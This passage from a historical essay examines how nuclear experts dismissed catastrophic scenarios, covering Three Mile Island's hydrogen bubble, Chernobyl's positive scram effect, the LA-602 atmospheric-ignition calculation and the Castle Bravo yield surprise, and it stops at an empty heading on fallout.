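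On 26 December 1978, three months before the accident at Three Mile Island began, a federal appeals court accepted the exclusion. It upheld the NRC's decision to approve a plant at Hutchinson Island, Florida, without a study of Class 9 accidents. The Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Hodder v. NRC* (1978), gives the reason as the "extreme improbability" of such accidents.

The annex formally affected only environmental statements, but the same confidence shaped other decisions. President Carter's inquiry, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), known as the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, found that the NRC had required an emergency plan for only two miles around the plant, and that no community within five miles had its own plan. Emergency planning had a low priority, partly because regulators trusted the plants' safeguards and partly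 because they did not want to alarm the public. Japanese regulators later resisted better emergency plans for much the same reasons.

The NRC had also considered requiring extra instruments to help operators diagnose an accident. The Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade body, objected, partly because it believed the instruments would cover Class 9 accidents. The requirement was still pending in March 1979, when several gauges at Three Mile Island went off their scales.

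### A stuck valve and a misleading water level

At four in the morning, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened at the top of the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that keeps the system under pressure. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed. Water and steam escaped for more than two hours.

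Emergency pumps started automatically. The operators, who were trained to watch the water level in the pressurizer, saw it rising and feared that the whole system was filling up, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. With a hole at the top of the pressurizer, the level can rise while the reactor is losing water, because the pressure drops, water elsewhere turns to steam, and the steam pushes water up into the pressurizer. The instruments showed pressure and temperature, but the operators had no direct indication that this combination meant the water was boiling.

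Much of the core was uncovered for long periods. The Kemeny Commission estimated that the cladding had failed on about 90 per cent of the fuel rods, and cited an NRC study that put the amount of melted fuel at between zero and a few tons. When engineers examined the inside of the vessel in the 1980s, they found that about half the core had melted.

Several people had foreseen this kind of accident. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also interfered with the emergency cooling, but the reactor was at only 9 per cent power and someone closed off the leak after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in a memorandum that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core, and a colleague urged the company to send operators clear instructions.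 An NRC official and an engineer at another utility raised related concerns. None of this reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

Three Mile Island fits the annex's definition of Class 9, a succession of failures with results worse than the design basis. But the annex's claim was about environmental risk, and the environmental consequences were small. The containment and the neighbouring building held almost all the radioactive iodine, and the commission expected so few extra cancers, possibly none, that nobody could ever detect them. So the accident is good evidence that the AEC had underestimated the probability of such accidents, but much weaker evidence that it was wrong about the risk. Better estimates of that probability were available by 1979. The commission noted that, according to the government's own Reactor Safety Study, an accident like this one should have been expected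 in the 400 reactor-years that American plants had run.

### The pressure spike on the first afternoon

The overheated cladding reacted with steam to produce hydrogen, as it would at Fukushima, and the hydrogen flowed out through the system into the containment. The containment at Three Mile Island was a large, strong concrete building filled with ordinary air, so the hydrogen had the oxygen it needed to burn. It burned at about 1:50 in the afternoon, nearly ten hours after the accident began.

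The pressure in the building jumped by 28 pounds per square inch (about 190 kilopascals). This was about twelve times the excess pressure that would release the wall panels of Unit 1's reactor building at Fukushima, but it did not seriously threaten this containment. A chart recorder in the control room registered the spike, but most people dealing with the accident did not recognise it as a hydrogen burn for the first few days. Some attributed it to an electrical fault. There was a long dispute over whether others at the plant had understood that the pressure had really risen and that something had exploded, because the answer bore on whether the plant's owner had withheld evidence of core damage.

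The instruments gave some support to the idea of a false reading. *Data Integrity Review of Three Mile Island Unit 2 Hydrogen Burn Data* notes that all 16 temperature sensors in the building showed a peak below 200 °F (93 °C). But the absolute temperature of a gas in a closed space rises roughly in proportion to its pressure, and the pressure had nearly tripled. That implies an average of about 1,200 °F (650 °C). Damage to organic materials showed that temperatures had passed 450 °F, and the air had lost oxygen, as it would in a fire. The burn was probably too brief for the sensors to heat up.

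The burn also contradicted a more specific claim than the one about Class 9. During licensing, the utility had stated, and the NRC had agreed, that after a large pipe break it would take weeks for a significant amount of hydrogen to build up in the containment. This may well have been true of a large pipe break. Federal rules required emergency cooling good enough to limit the reaction that produces hydrogen to 1 per cent of the zirconium cladding, and if the cooling worked, the other sources would produce hydrogen slowly. At Three Mile Island the leak was small, the operators had turned the cooling down, and the commission estimated that 44 to 63 per cent of the zirconium had reacted. The claim did not cover this kind of accident, and the people responding to it were not prepared for hydrogen on the first day.

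### The bubble that could not explode

Some of the hydrogen stayed in the reactor and formed a bubble at the top of the steel vessel. By the third day, Friday 30 March, NRC officials had begun to worry about it. The vessel held no air, but the water below the bubble was in contact with intensely radioactive fuel, and radiation splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. If enough oxygen entered the bubble, a spark or enough heat might ignite it and break open the vessel.

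On Sunday morning Roger Mattson, who directed the NRC's Division of Systems Safety, and other staff met three of the agency's five commissioners. According to Mattson's testimony, which the Kemeny Commission quotes, they agreed that the bubble was 5 per cent oxygen and was gaining about one percentage point a day. They assumed that it could burn at 5 per cent oxygen and detonate at 11 per cent. By those figures the gas was already flammable, and it could detonate in about six days.

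The trouble lay in the rate. When radiation hits water it breaks some of the molecules into fragments, mainly hydrogen atoms (H) and hydroxyl radicals (OH). Most of these find each other and turn back into water, but some pair up as hydrogen gas (H₂) and hydrogen peroxide (H₂O₂). Peroxide then breaks down and releases oxygen:

2H₂O₂ → 2H₂O + O₂

If nothing else happened, oxygen would build up. But when the water already contains plenty of dissolved hydrogen, two other reactions take over:

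OH + H₂ → H₂O + H

H + H₂O₂ → H₂O + OH

Together, the two reactions turn one molecule of hydrogen and one of peroxide into two of water. The second reaction also regenerates the hydroxyl radical that the first uses up, so the pair can repeat many times. Hydrogen atoms react with any oxygen that forms, turning it into peroxide, which the same cycle destroys. Radiation therefore drives recombination as well as the splitting of water. A large bubble under high pressure keeps a lot of hydrogen dissolved in the water, which makes a build-up of oxygen even less likely.

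Operators of pressurised water reactors like this one rely on this chemistry every day, keeping some hydrogen in the cooling water to remove the oxygen. Victor Stello, who ran the NRC's operating reactors division, made this point on Sunday morning to Harold Denton, the agency's senior official at the site. The agency had also ignored correct information from a Babcock & Wilcox employee and some of its own staff.

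Mattson and Stello had not spoken since Friday. They met in an airport hangar minutes before President Carter landed at one o'clock, and Stello told Mattson that the calculation was wrong. Mattson recalled him adding, "I can't prove it yet, but I don't believe it." National laboratories and naval reactor specialists supported Mattson. Denton had about five minutes to decide what to tell the President, and he reported that the experts were uncertain. Staff spent the next two hours telephoning specialists, including people at Westinghouse and General Electric, and by three o'clock Mattson agreed that there would be no explosion.

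The news spread slowly. Shortly before four, three commissioners in the Washington area were still discussing the conflicting estimates, and one of them telephoned the site to suggest evacuating everyone within two miles. Joseph Hendrie, the NRC's chairman, was at the site and told him that the hydrogen would capture any oxygen. The NRC did not publicly announce its mistake that day, nor did it tell the governor of Pennsylvania.

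The harm done by this alarm is hard to separate from the harm done by the accident. On Friday, after officials had misread a release of radiation, the governor advised pregnant women and small children to leave, and many other people left over the weekend. The bubble kept evacuation under discussion for two more days, while county officials hurriedly planned evacuations out to as far as 20 miles and worried callers swamped their offices. Dauphin County threatened to order its own evacuation on Sunday morning unless the state gave it better information. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the accident's most serious effect on health was severe but short-lived mental stress, and named the bubble as one of several causes.

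### Comparing the evidence

The people who raised the alarm had better excuses than the people who excluded Class 9 accidents. They were working under great pressure on a problem they had never analysed, and they produced figures that a colleague could challenge. The AEC and the NRC had more than seven years before the accident to supply the analysis the annex lacked. Even after the Reactor Safety Study produced some estimates, environmental statements kept citing the annex's conclusion.

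Stello's claim was also an impossibility argument, and it was correct. It assumed that the water contained plenty of hydrogen, which nobody doubted, since the hydrogen had caused the alarm. The claim applied only to the inside of the vessel. Hydrogen from the same core had already burned in the containment, where there was air, so "the hydrogen cannot explode" would have been false of the plant as a whole. Haruki Madarame left out this kind of limit when he reassured Japan's prime minister in 2011.

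Stello deserved to be taken seriously, even though more of the experts in the hangar agreed with Mattson, because he could name the reaction missing from the other side's calculation and point to working reactors that depended on it. Denton was still right to report doubt, because Stello could not yet prove his point and a wrong reassurance might have led to deaths. The NRC's worse failures were taking so long to compare the two arguments and not making the answer public.

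### Conviction and the new rules

The Kemeny Commission traced the accident to attitudes more than to equipment. Plants had run for years without evidence of harm to the public, and the belief that they were safe enough "grew into a conviction". Regulators and companies studied in great detail what would happen if a huge pipe suddenly broke, and assumed that if a plant could handle that, lesser accidents needed little attention. Mattson told the commission that people had thought of the operator as "a force for good" who could only improve matters.

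The rules also let important parts go unreviewed. The NRC concentrated on equipment labelled "safety-related". The relief valve did not have that label because a second valve behind it could stop a leak, and the second valve did not have it because the relief valve was in front of it. Relief valves had stuck open at Babcock & Wilcox plants nine times before the accident.

The commission also asked whether Three Mile Island had come close to a catastrophe. It calculated that even after a full meltdown, the containment and the rock beneath it would very probably have kept in most of the radioactivity. It said it could not be certain and, unlike the 1971 annex, listed what it had left out, including further operator mistakes and the openings for pipes, cables and doors in the containment walls.

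In June 1980 the NRC withdrew the annex. An NRC paper on the options had described Class 9 as a "vaguely defined grouping". From July, applicants had to discuss the probability and consequences of accidents that could melt the core. In *Class 9 Accident Analyses*, a letter about the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the NRC asked for an analysis of accidents that were very improbable but "physically possible". The new policy did not by itself reopen reviews the NRC had already finished.

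The hydrogen rules took longer. In 1981 the NRC made nitrogen compulsory in the small containments of most American boiling water reactors. In 1985 it required plants with two types of medium-sized containment to cope with the hydrogen that 75 per cent of the fuel cladding could produce. Most did so by installing igniters, electrical devices that burn the gas off before much can collect. Large containments like the one at Three Mile Island needed neither, because they could survive a burn. The rules covered hydrogen inside the containment but not hydrogen that leaked into the surrounding building, where it later exploded at Fukushima and destroyed the upper floors. In 2003 the NRC concluded that the slow build-up of hydrogen after a large pipe break added little to the risk and stopped requiring equipment to deal with it, but kept the nitrogen and the igniters.

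## Chernobyl, 1986: a known defect thought never to matter

At 01:23 on 26 April 1986, a power surge during a test destroyed the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station, near Pripyat in northern Ukraine, then part of the Soviet Union. The wreck released large amounts of radioactive material for more than a week. Thirty-one plant workers and emergency responders died, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), and 135,000 people had to leave the surrounding area.

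Seconds before the explosion, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. More than two years earlier, Soviet engineers had discovered that under some conditions, shutting down this type of reactor could briefly raise its power. They wrote to each other about it and proposed remedies, but the defect remained on the night of the test.

### How a shutdown could raise the power

The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which about 1,660 vertical tubes of fuel and cooling water run through a stack of graphite 7 metres high and nearly 12 metres across. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. The graphite slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to do so. The water carries away the heat but also absorbs some of the neutrons.

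Steam absorbs far fewer neutrons than water. When more of the water in an RBMK boils, more neutrons are left to split uranium, the power rises, and the extra heat boils more water. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, the "voids" being steam bubbles. In most other power reactors, the water also slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium, so boiling weakens the chain reaction.

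Engineers measure such effects against β, the small fraction of neutrons that emerge late, typically some seconds after a nucleus splits. A disturbance well below β changes the power slowly enough for people and machines to respond, but one above β can multiply the power within a second. At the first RBMK, near Leningrad, the measured void effect was −0.22β when the fuel was fresh and the core held 211 extra absorbers. Once the fuel had burned for a while and only 32 absorbers remained, it was +5.1β. The effect became this large because the designers had wanted to get as much energy as possible out of each load of fuel.

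The second problem was in the control rods. Operators lowered most of them into the core from above to absorb neutrons. Below the absorbing part of most rods hung about 4.5 metres of graphite, often called a "tip", which kept water out of the channel while the rod was up. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and the same below. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the water below it. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the chain reaction sped up at the bottom of the core while the absorbing part was only just entering at the top.

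This is the positive scram effect (a "scram" is an emergency shutdown). One rod makes little difference, and a rod that is already partly in starts absorbing more neutrons as soon as it moves. The effect is dangerous when most of the rods are fully raised and start down together. Operators expressed how far the rods were in as an equivalent number of rods, called the operating reactivity margin. Calculations after the accident showed that with a margin of 30 rods, a shutdown slowed the reaction strongly. With 15, it removed less than β of reactivity in the first six seconds. With 7, it added reactivity for the first eight seconds. Full insertion took 18 seconds. The core was also so large that its top and bottom could behave almost like separate reactors, so slowing the reaction at the top did not necessarily slow it at the bottom.

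### The warnings of 1983 and 1984

Engineers saw the effect in November and December 1983, while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Unit 4 at Chernobyl. The fullest account is a 1991 report by a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg. It is an annex to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7 after the advisory group that wrote it.

On 23 December 1983 the Kurchatov Institute, which had scientific responsibility for the RBMK, described in a letter how the effect could arise. In its example, which was an ordinary situation, one of the two turbines switches off, the power falls to half, and a shutdown then adds reactivity. The institute expected a more thorough analysis to find other dangerous situations. In February 1984 the institute that designed the reactor told the plants that it planned to limit the number of fully raised rods to 150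 and keep the others at least half a metre inside the core. It never imposed the limit, which was too lax anyway, since Shteynberg's commission found that it would have allowed a margin of only three to five rods.

Better remedies were available, including longer absorbers, rods without the column of water beneath them, and a separate fast shutdown system. The Kurchatov Institute had called for a faster shutdown system in 1976, after an accident at the Leningrad plant. Officials blamed that accident on a manufacturing defect, and the staff at Chernobyl never learned its real causes.

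INSAG-7 attributes the inaction to a widespread belief that the circumstances in which the effect mattered "would never occur". It qualifies this with "apparently", names nobody who held the belief and cites no document from before the accident. This impossibility argument is therefore less well documented than those in Japan's blackout guideline and the American annex on Class 9 accidents. The warnings and the failure to act on them are much better documented. The Kurchatov letter shows that at least some of the experts did not think the conditions far-fetched.

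A related argument about steam is better documented. In the early 1970s, the designers calculated that if a large pipe broke and the core lost its water, reactivity would rise to +2β and then turn negative, so the reactor would shut itself down. They therefore did not consider how to shut it down after such a leak. Calculations in 1980, 1985 and 1987 gave +5β instead, which means a runaway reaction. The designers had authority, named a specific accident and put their reasoning in a safety report, but their model was wrong. Limited computing power was partly to blame, but measurements at working reactors had also disagreed with the design values for years, and nobody resolved the discrepancy.

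Many sayings about the RBMK's supposed safety have no clear source. The commission reports that senior designers, whom it does not name, kept insisting the reactor was extremely safe, and that this made the staff complacent. A. K. Kalugin of the Kurchatov Institute wrote in 1990 that years of running military reactors without accidents had persuaded people that correct instructions were enough to guarantee safety.

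### How the conditions arose

The rods could therefore be relied on only if operators kept enough of them in the core. The written procedures called for a margin of 26 to 30 rods at full power, and for an immediate shutdown if it fell to 15. But they described the margin as a way to keep the power even across the core. Nobody had told the operators that the margin also determined whether the emergency shutdown would work. The control room had no gauge for it, and the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres away and took 10 to 15 minutes.

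The test was meant to show whether a turbine spinning to a stop after a power cut could run the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. Operators began reducing power from 3,200 megawatts of heat early on 25 April. At 14:00 the grid controller asked them to wait, and the reactor ran at half power until 23:10.

At 00:28 the power dropped unexpectedly from about 500 megawatts to 30. INSAG-1, the 1986 summary report, attributed this to operator error, but later inquiries could not establish the cause. After a fall in power, xenon, a fission by-product that absorbs neutrons, builds up in the fuel. The operators raised more control rods to overcome it, and by about 01:00 they had brought the power back up to 200 megawatts. The test plan called for at least 700, but they decided to go ahead.

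They also had all eight main pumps running, two more than usual. With so much water flowing and so little heat, the core held hardly any steam, and the water entering it was almost at boiling point. A small rise in power could then produce a lot of steam, especially near the bottom. Calculations after the accident put the margin then at about 8 rods.

The test began at 01:23:04. Four of the pumps slowed with the turbine, and the flow of water fell by 10 to 15 per cent over the next 35 seconds. The commission found no rise in power in that time and nothing that required the operators to step in. At 01:23:40 the senior reactor control engineer pressed the shutdown button, and nobody has established why. Three seconds later, alarms showed that the power was too high and rising too fast. Fuel broke up and burst the tubes around it. The space around the core could withstand the pressure of steam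 from only two burst tubes, and the pressure lifted the reactor's lid, which tore the remaining tubes. The operating log records severe shocks at 01:24, with the rods stuck partway down.

The rods very likely played a part in this, but it is not certain. When the Kurchatov Institute compared 13 possible causes with the recorded data, only the effect of the rods fitted. But none of three detailed computer models reproduced the alarms at three seconds, and their estimates of the surge ranged from 3.5 to about 80 times the starting power. INSAG-7 calls the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor" and allows that the falling flow of water may have started the surge.

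The commission described how a crew could have brought the reactor to this state without breaking any rules. The procedures allowed the reactor to run at full power with a margin of 26 rods. If an automatic system then cut the power to 200 or 300 megawatts, xenon could have brought the margin below 15 about an hour later. The procedures then required the crew to shut the reactor down, which could have caused the same accident. Whoever believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise had apparently not checked what the plant's own rules permitted.

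### The first hours

For some hours after the explosion, the plant's managers told their superiors that the reactor was intact. The evidence for what they said and believed comes largely from survivors' memoirs and interviews, so the details are less certain than the reactor readings. By these accounts, an engineer looked down at the wreckage from a roof and reported that the core was gone, but the managers did not believe him. Many radiation meters had gone off their scales, and managers passed on the highest reading as though it were the true level.

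Workers spent much of the night opening valves to send water to the destroyed reactor, and several received fatal doses of radiation. Unit 3, in the same building, kept running until about 05:00, and Units 1 and 2 until early the next day. The evacuation of Pripyat began at about 14:00 on 27 April, some 36 hours after the explosion. The managers' denial cannot explain all of that delay, because officials sent from Moscow had understood by the evening of 26 April that the reactor was destroyed.

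People trained to believe that an RBMK could not explode could reasonably have guessed at first that the reactor was damaged but intact. That guess became much less reasonable once pieces of graphite were lying on the ground outside.

### From blaming operators to blaming the design

In August 1986, Soviet experts explained the accident to an international meeting in Vienna. Their report, *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy, 1986), attributed it to "a combination of several unlikely events", chiefly rule violations by the operators. It mentioned the void effect but not the positive scram effect, and still included the claim that the large number of rods made up for their slow speed.

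On 1 May 1986, five days after the accident, V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute wrote to its director blaming the reactor's design, including the control rods. In June, a scientific council under the same director attributed the accident to staff errors. Western analysts later had difficulty reproducing the power surge from the void effect alone and looked for another mechanism. Soviet experts did not acknowledge the positive scram effect abroad until 1987.

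INSAG-1 relied on what the Soviet experts had said in Vienna, and INSAG-7 corrected it on several points:

| Point | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Running below 700 megawatts | The rules forbade it | No such rule existed, though it should have |
| Switching off the emergency cooling | A violation | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval, and did not affect the accident |
| Blocking the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | The shutdown would have saved the reactor | The shutdown might have destroyed it slightly earlier |
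| Too few rods in the core | A violation | A violation, but the operators did not know how dangerous it was |

The third correction is the most telling, because the automatic shutdown would have dropped the same rods.

INSAG-7 still called the operators' critical actions "most ill judged" and objected particularly to their changing the test on the spot when the reactor did not reach the planned power. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, thought the report remained unfair to them. He argued in Nuclear Engineering International that the automatic controls had coped with the falling flow of water and that the power had not risen before the shutdown. Dyatlov had gone to prison over the accident and had a strong motive to blame the design, but Shteynberg's commission agreed with him on this point.

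The later account seems to me​ the more credible one.

It explains why an ordinary crew could destroy a reactor. Psychologists who studied the Chernobyl staff found them no better or worse than staff at other Soviet plants.

### Changes to the other reactors

The Los Angeles Times' *Another Chernobyl ‘Not Possible,’ Soviets Assert* reported a new assurance in August 1986. By then the Soviet authorities had announced extra absorbers, a higher minimum margin and a rule that kept the rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core. The larger changes came over the next few years, and INSAG-7 describes them largely on the word of Soviet officials:

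- **Void effect:** Plants put 80 to 90 extra absorbers in each core, raised the normal margin to between 43 and 48 rods, and began switching to more enriched fuel. The first two steps cut the void effect to about +β.
- **Rods:** New rods had longer absorbing sections and left no column of water at the bottom of the channel. Full insertion took 12 seconds instead of 18.
- **Fast shutdown:** A separate set of 24 rods could enter the core in under 2.5 seconds and remove more than 2β.
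- **Operation:** Control rooms got a display of the margin, disabling the emergency protection required two keys, and steady running below 700 megawatts became forbidden.

Soviet modellers calculated that with these changes a reactor in the same initial state would shut down quickly enough. All three of their models gave this result, although none had fully reproduced the accident. In 1991 Shteynberg's commission remarked that promises that such an accident could not happen again sounded to the public just like the earlier promises that the RBMK was safe.

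## Two calculations about nuclear weapons: igniting the atmosphere and Castle Bravo

Experts dismissed dangers at Fukushima, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and accidents followed. In the 1940s, physicists in the American nuclear weapons programme correctly dismissed a much larger danger, that a bomb might ignite the Earth's atmosphere. In 1954 the same programme tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that was more than twice as powerful as expected, and its radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands that the planners had thought safe.

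### Before the first test

Edward Teller raised the possibility that a fission bomb could ignite the atmosphere at a 1942 meeting of physicists in Berkeley, California. A fission bomb, which gets its energy by splitting uranium or plutonium nuclei, makes the air around it extremely hot. Nuclei in a hot gas move fast, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made the neighbouring air hot enough to fuse as well, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

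Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to discuss the problem with Arthur Compton, the head of the project's laboratory in Chicago. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), they concluded that they needed more experiments to rule out a runaway reaction. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that the first bomb would not produce the temperature or pressure needed for such a reaction. But when that bomb exploded in the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

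By then the idea had become a joke among the scientists. Bethe recalled in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that Enrico Fermi took mock bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, a senior science administrator who watched the test, thought for a moment that it had, because the flash was so long and bright.

The best-known written argument is LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller dated August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but it remains unpublished, so it is unclear how closely the reasoning before Trinity resembled LA-602. In October 1945 Teller told Fermi that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because the scientists had then relied on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller wanted to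 build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to emphasize that contrast.

LA-602 is therefore an advance prediction about the hydrogen bombs that the United States began testing in the 1950s, not about Trinity.

### The argument of LA-602

A nuclear fire can spread through air only if each new region it reaches gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the rates of energy gain and loss over a wide range of temperatures. Because so much was uncertain, they chose to overestimate the danger.

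They started with the gain. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei rearrange more easily than oxygen nuclei do. The reaction they used turns two nitrogen nuclei into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus:

¹⁴N + ¹⁴N → ²⁴Mg + ⁴He + 17.7 MeV

An MeV, or million electronvolts, is a unit of energy. Physicists also use it for temperature, and 1 MeV corresponds to about 12 billion degrees. The energy gained per second, for each nitrogen nucleus, is

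gain = ½ × n × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

Here n is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a given volume, v is the speed at which two of them approach each other, and σ, the cross section, is the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. The angle brackets mean an average over all the speeds in the gas. The factor of one half appears because each reaction uses up two nuclei.

Nobody knew σ, so the three physicists used the full geometric size of the nuclei, as though every collision caused a reaction, and assumed that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV. In a second version, they accounted for the electrical repulsion between nuclei, which makes fusion much rarer at lower temperatures.

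The energy is lost mainly through electrons. The products of fusion transfer energy to other nuclei, which transfer some of it to electrons. Fast electrons emit X-rays when a nucleus deflects them, and the energy escapes because air is transparent to these X-rays.

This step could fail if the hot region trapped its own radiation. Wiescher and Langanke note that the Trinity fireball was opaque and held its heat in. LA-602 also covers that case. At the relevant temperatures, filling the space with radiation would take far more energy than the fusion reactions could supply, so the gas would still cool.

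The physicists called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the "safety factor". A fire could spread only if this ratio fell below 1, and they found that it stayed above 1 at every temperature. It shrank as the air got hotter, because faster nuclei overcome their repulsion more often. The physicists called this "disquieting". Near 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees, the losses were only about twice the gains.

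A factor of two is a small margin when the atmosphere is at stake, but the physicists also asked whether a bomb could heat enough air to such a temperature. In a small hot region, the products of fusion would escape before giving up their energy, so they considered a sphere of air 57 metres in radius. Even if all the energy went into the air, heating the sphere to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, compared with roughly one kilogram in the Trinity bomb. They thought that at most 1 per cent of the energy would go into the air.

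A hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb of the same energy, because less of its energy turns into radiation inside the bomb. But the physicists calculated that even a thermonuclear device would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres to start a reaction in the air. In a region that large, many X-rays would hit hot electrons on their way out and carry off extra energy (inverse Compton scattering). The physicists expected this to stop the reaction within a few hundred metres. They also found that hydrogen in steam rising from the oceans would not add significantly to the danger.

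They were inconsistent about how firmly they ruled out a self-propagating reaction. They began the summary by calling one not "likely" and ended it by calling one in air "impossible", but in the conclusion they wrote only that it is "unreasonable to expect" one. The project's secret official history went further and described the impossibility as "assured by science and common sense".

The physicists admitted that "some other less simple mode of burning" might keep itself going. They added that even a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through ground shock and radioactive contamination of the air. They thought further work was highly desirable because the argument was complicated and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

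### Three in a million

In a popular version of this story, Compton had decided to stop the bomb project if the chance of destroying the world proved greater than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. This version appeared in an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. Buck quoted him as saying that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the risk, a remark reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

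It is unclear where the number came from. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that LA-602 contains no probability and no basis for calculating one. In 2000, Kent, a Cambridge physicist, asked Bethe about the number through an intermediary. Bethe thought that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

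Kent still believes that Compton said it, because Compton never corrected an article that made him look willing to risk humanity's survival. That is reasonable but not conclusive, since Compton died in 1962. If he did say it, the number is evidence of the risk he thought acceptable in wartime, not of the actual risk. Even a calculated risk just under three in a million would not have been much comfort, because the calculation was far more likely than that to contain a mistake.

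### Measuring the reaction

The worry persisted after LA-602 because the bombs got bigger and some tests took place under water, where there is more hydrogen and the material is denser. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen, oxygen and other nuclei of similar mass fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who made the measurements, recalled that for security reasons nobody told them directly why anyone wanted the results. The secrecy also helped guard against bias, though by accident, because people who don't know which result would be reassuring can hardly lean towards it.

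The measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed, so the true safety factor was larger than calculated. Wiescher and Langanke add that bombs heat the air to only a few million degrees. That is tens of thousands of times lower than the temperature at which the safety margin looked small.

In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, asked what it would take to start such a fire on purpose. They concluded that nothing could make a nuclear detonation spread through the Earth's air or oceans. For one to spread through the oceans, they would have to contain about twenty times as much deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, as they do. Even then the trigger would have to release 20 million megatons, about 400,000 times the energy of the largest bomb ever exploded, which the Soviet Union tested in 1961.

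These results are better evidence for LA-602 than the survival of the atmosphere, which could have been luck.

### The yield of Castle Bravo

Castle Bravo, the first in a series of hydrogen bomb tests in the Marshall Islands, exploded at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. Its yield was 15 megatons (equivalent to 15 million tons of TNT), about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The planners had expected six megatons, according to a National Security Archive dossier quoted in *It's the 70th Anniversary of the Castle Bravo Nuclear Test* (Pierce, 2024). Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the prediction as 6 to 7 megatons.

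For decades, the standard explanation was a mistake about lithium. The bomb's fuel combined lithium with deuterium. About 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, and the rest was the heavier lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen, which fuses readily with deuterium and releases a lot of energy:

⁶Li + n → ⁴He + ³H

In the standard account, the designers treated lithium-7 as nearly inert. But a fast neutron can split it too:

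⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

This reaction makes tritium without using up the neutron, which comes out slower and can then make more tritium from lithium-6. It needs neutrons above about 3 MeV, and fusion between deuterium and tritium produces many at 14 MeV. At that energy, lithium-7 yields about ten times as much tritium as lithium-6 does. If the designers left this reaction out, they failed to count more than half the lithium in the bomb as fuel.

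The history of the measurements seems to fit this explanation. On the day of the test, a physics journal published a Los Alamos paper with an estimate of one part of this reaction, about a seventh of the modern value. By July 1954 Los Alamos had a figure more than six times higher, close to today's. Physicists knew enough about lithium-7 by 1954 that they should have expected it to produce tritium.

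Bates and Chadwick (2024), two Los Alamos scientists, call the explanation "false" in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. Modern Los Alamos computer codes show that reactions on lithium-7 did not contribute very significantly to Bravo's yield, and Livermore's codes gave similar results in an independent check that the two scientists requested. The designers did treat lithium-7 crudely, but that was not why their prediction was so far off. Bates and Chadwick suspect an error elsewhere, perhaps in the equations describing how the bomb's materials behave under extreme pressure, and say the real cause may never be fully understood.

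The two laboratories published their conclusion without the detailed calculation, so outsiders have to trust them. Their modern calculations are still stronger evidence than a story that participants told long afterwards. The lithium story had become a standard illustration of an incomplete model. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article about lawsuits against particle colliders, takes the example from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg and asks whether the theory behind collider safety could be as flawed. Castle Bravo is still an example of a model that failed, but nobody can now say with confidence which part of the model was wrong.

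The yield was not a complete surprise either. According to *Castle Bravo*, an official history (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), the designers had also calculated an upper limit for safety planning that allowed for a yield as large as 15 megatons. They sent it to the test's scientific leaders on 18 February 1954 and described it as a yield "which is not expected but should be allowed for". William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had already ordered aircraft to stay far enough away to allow for a yield above 15 megatons, which may have saved their crews. The history comes from Los Alamos and a Defense Department agency and tends to defend the people who ran the test, but on this point it cites messages from before the explosion.

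### The fallout forecast

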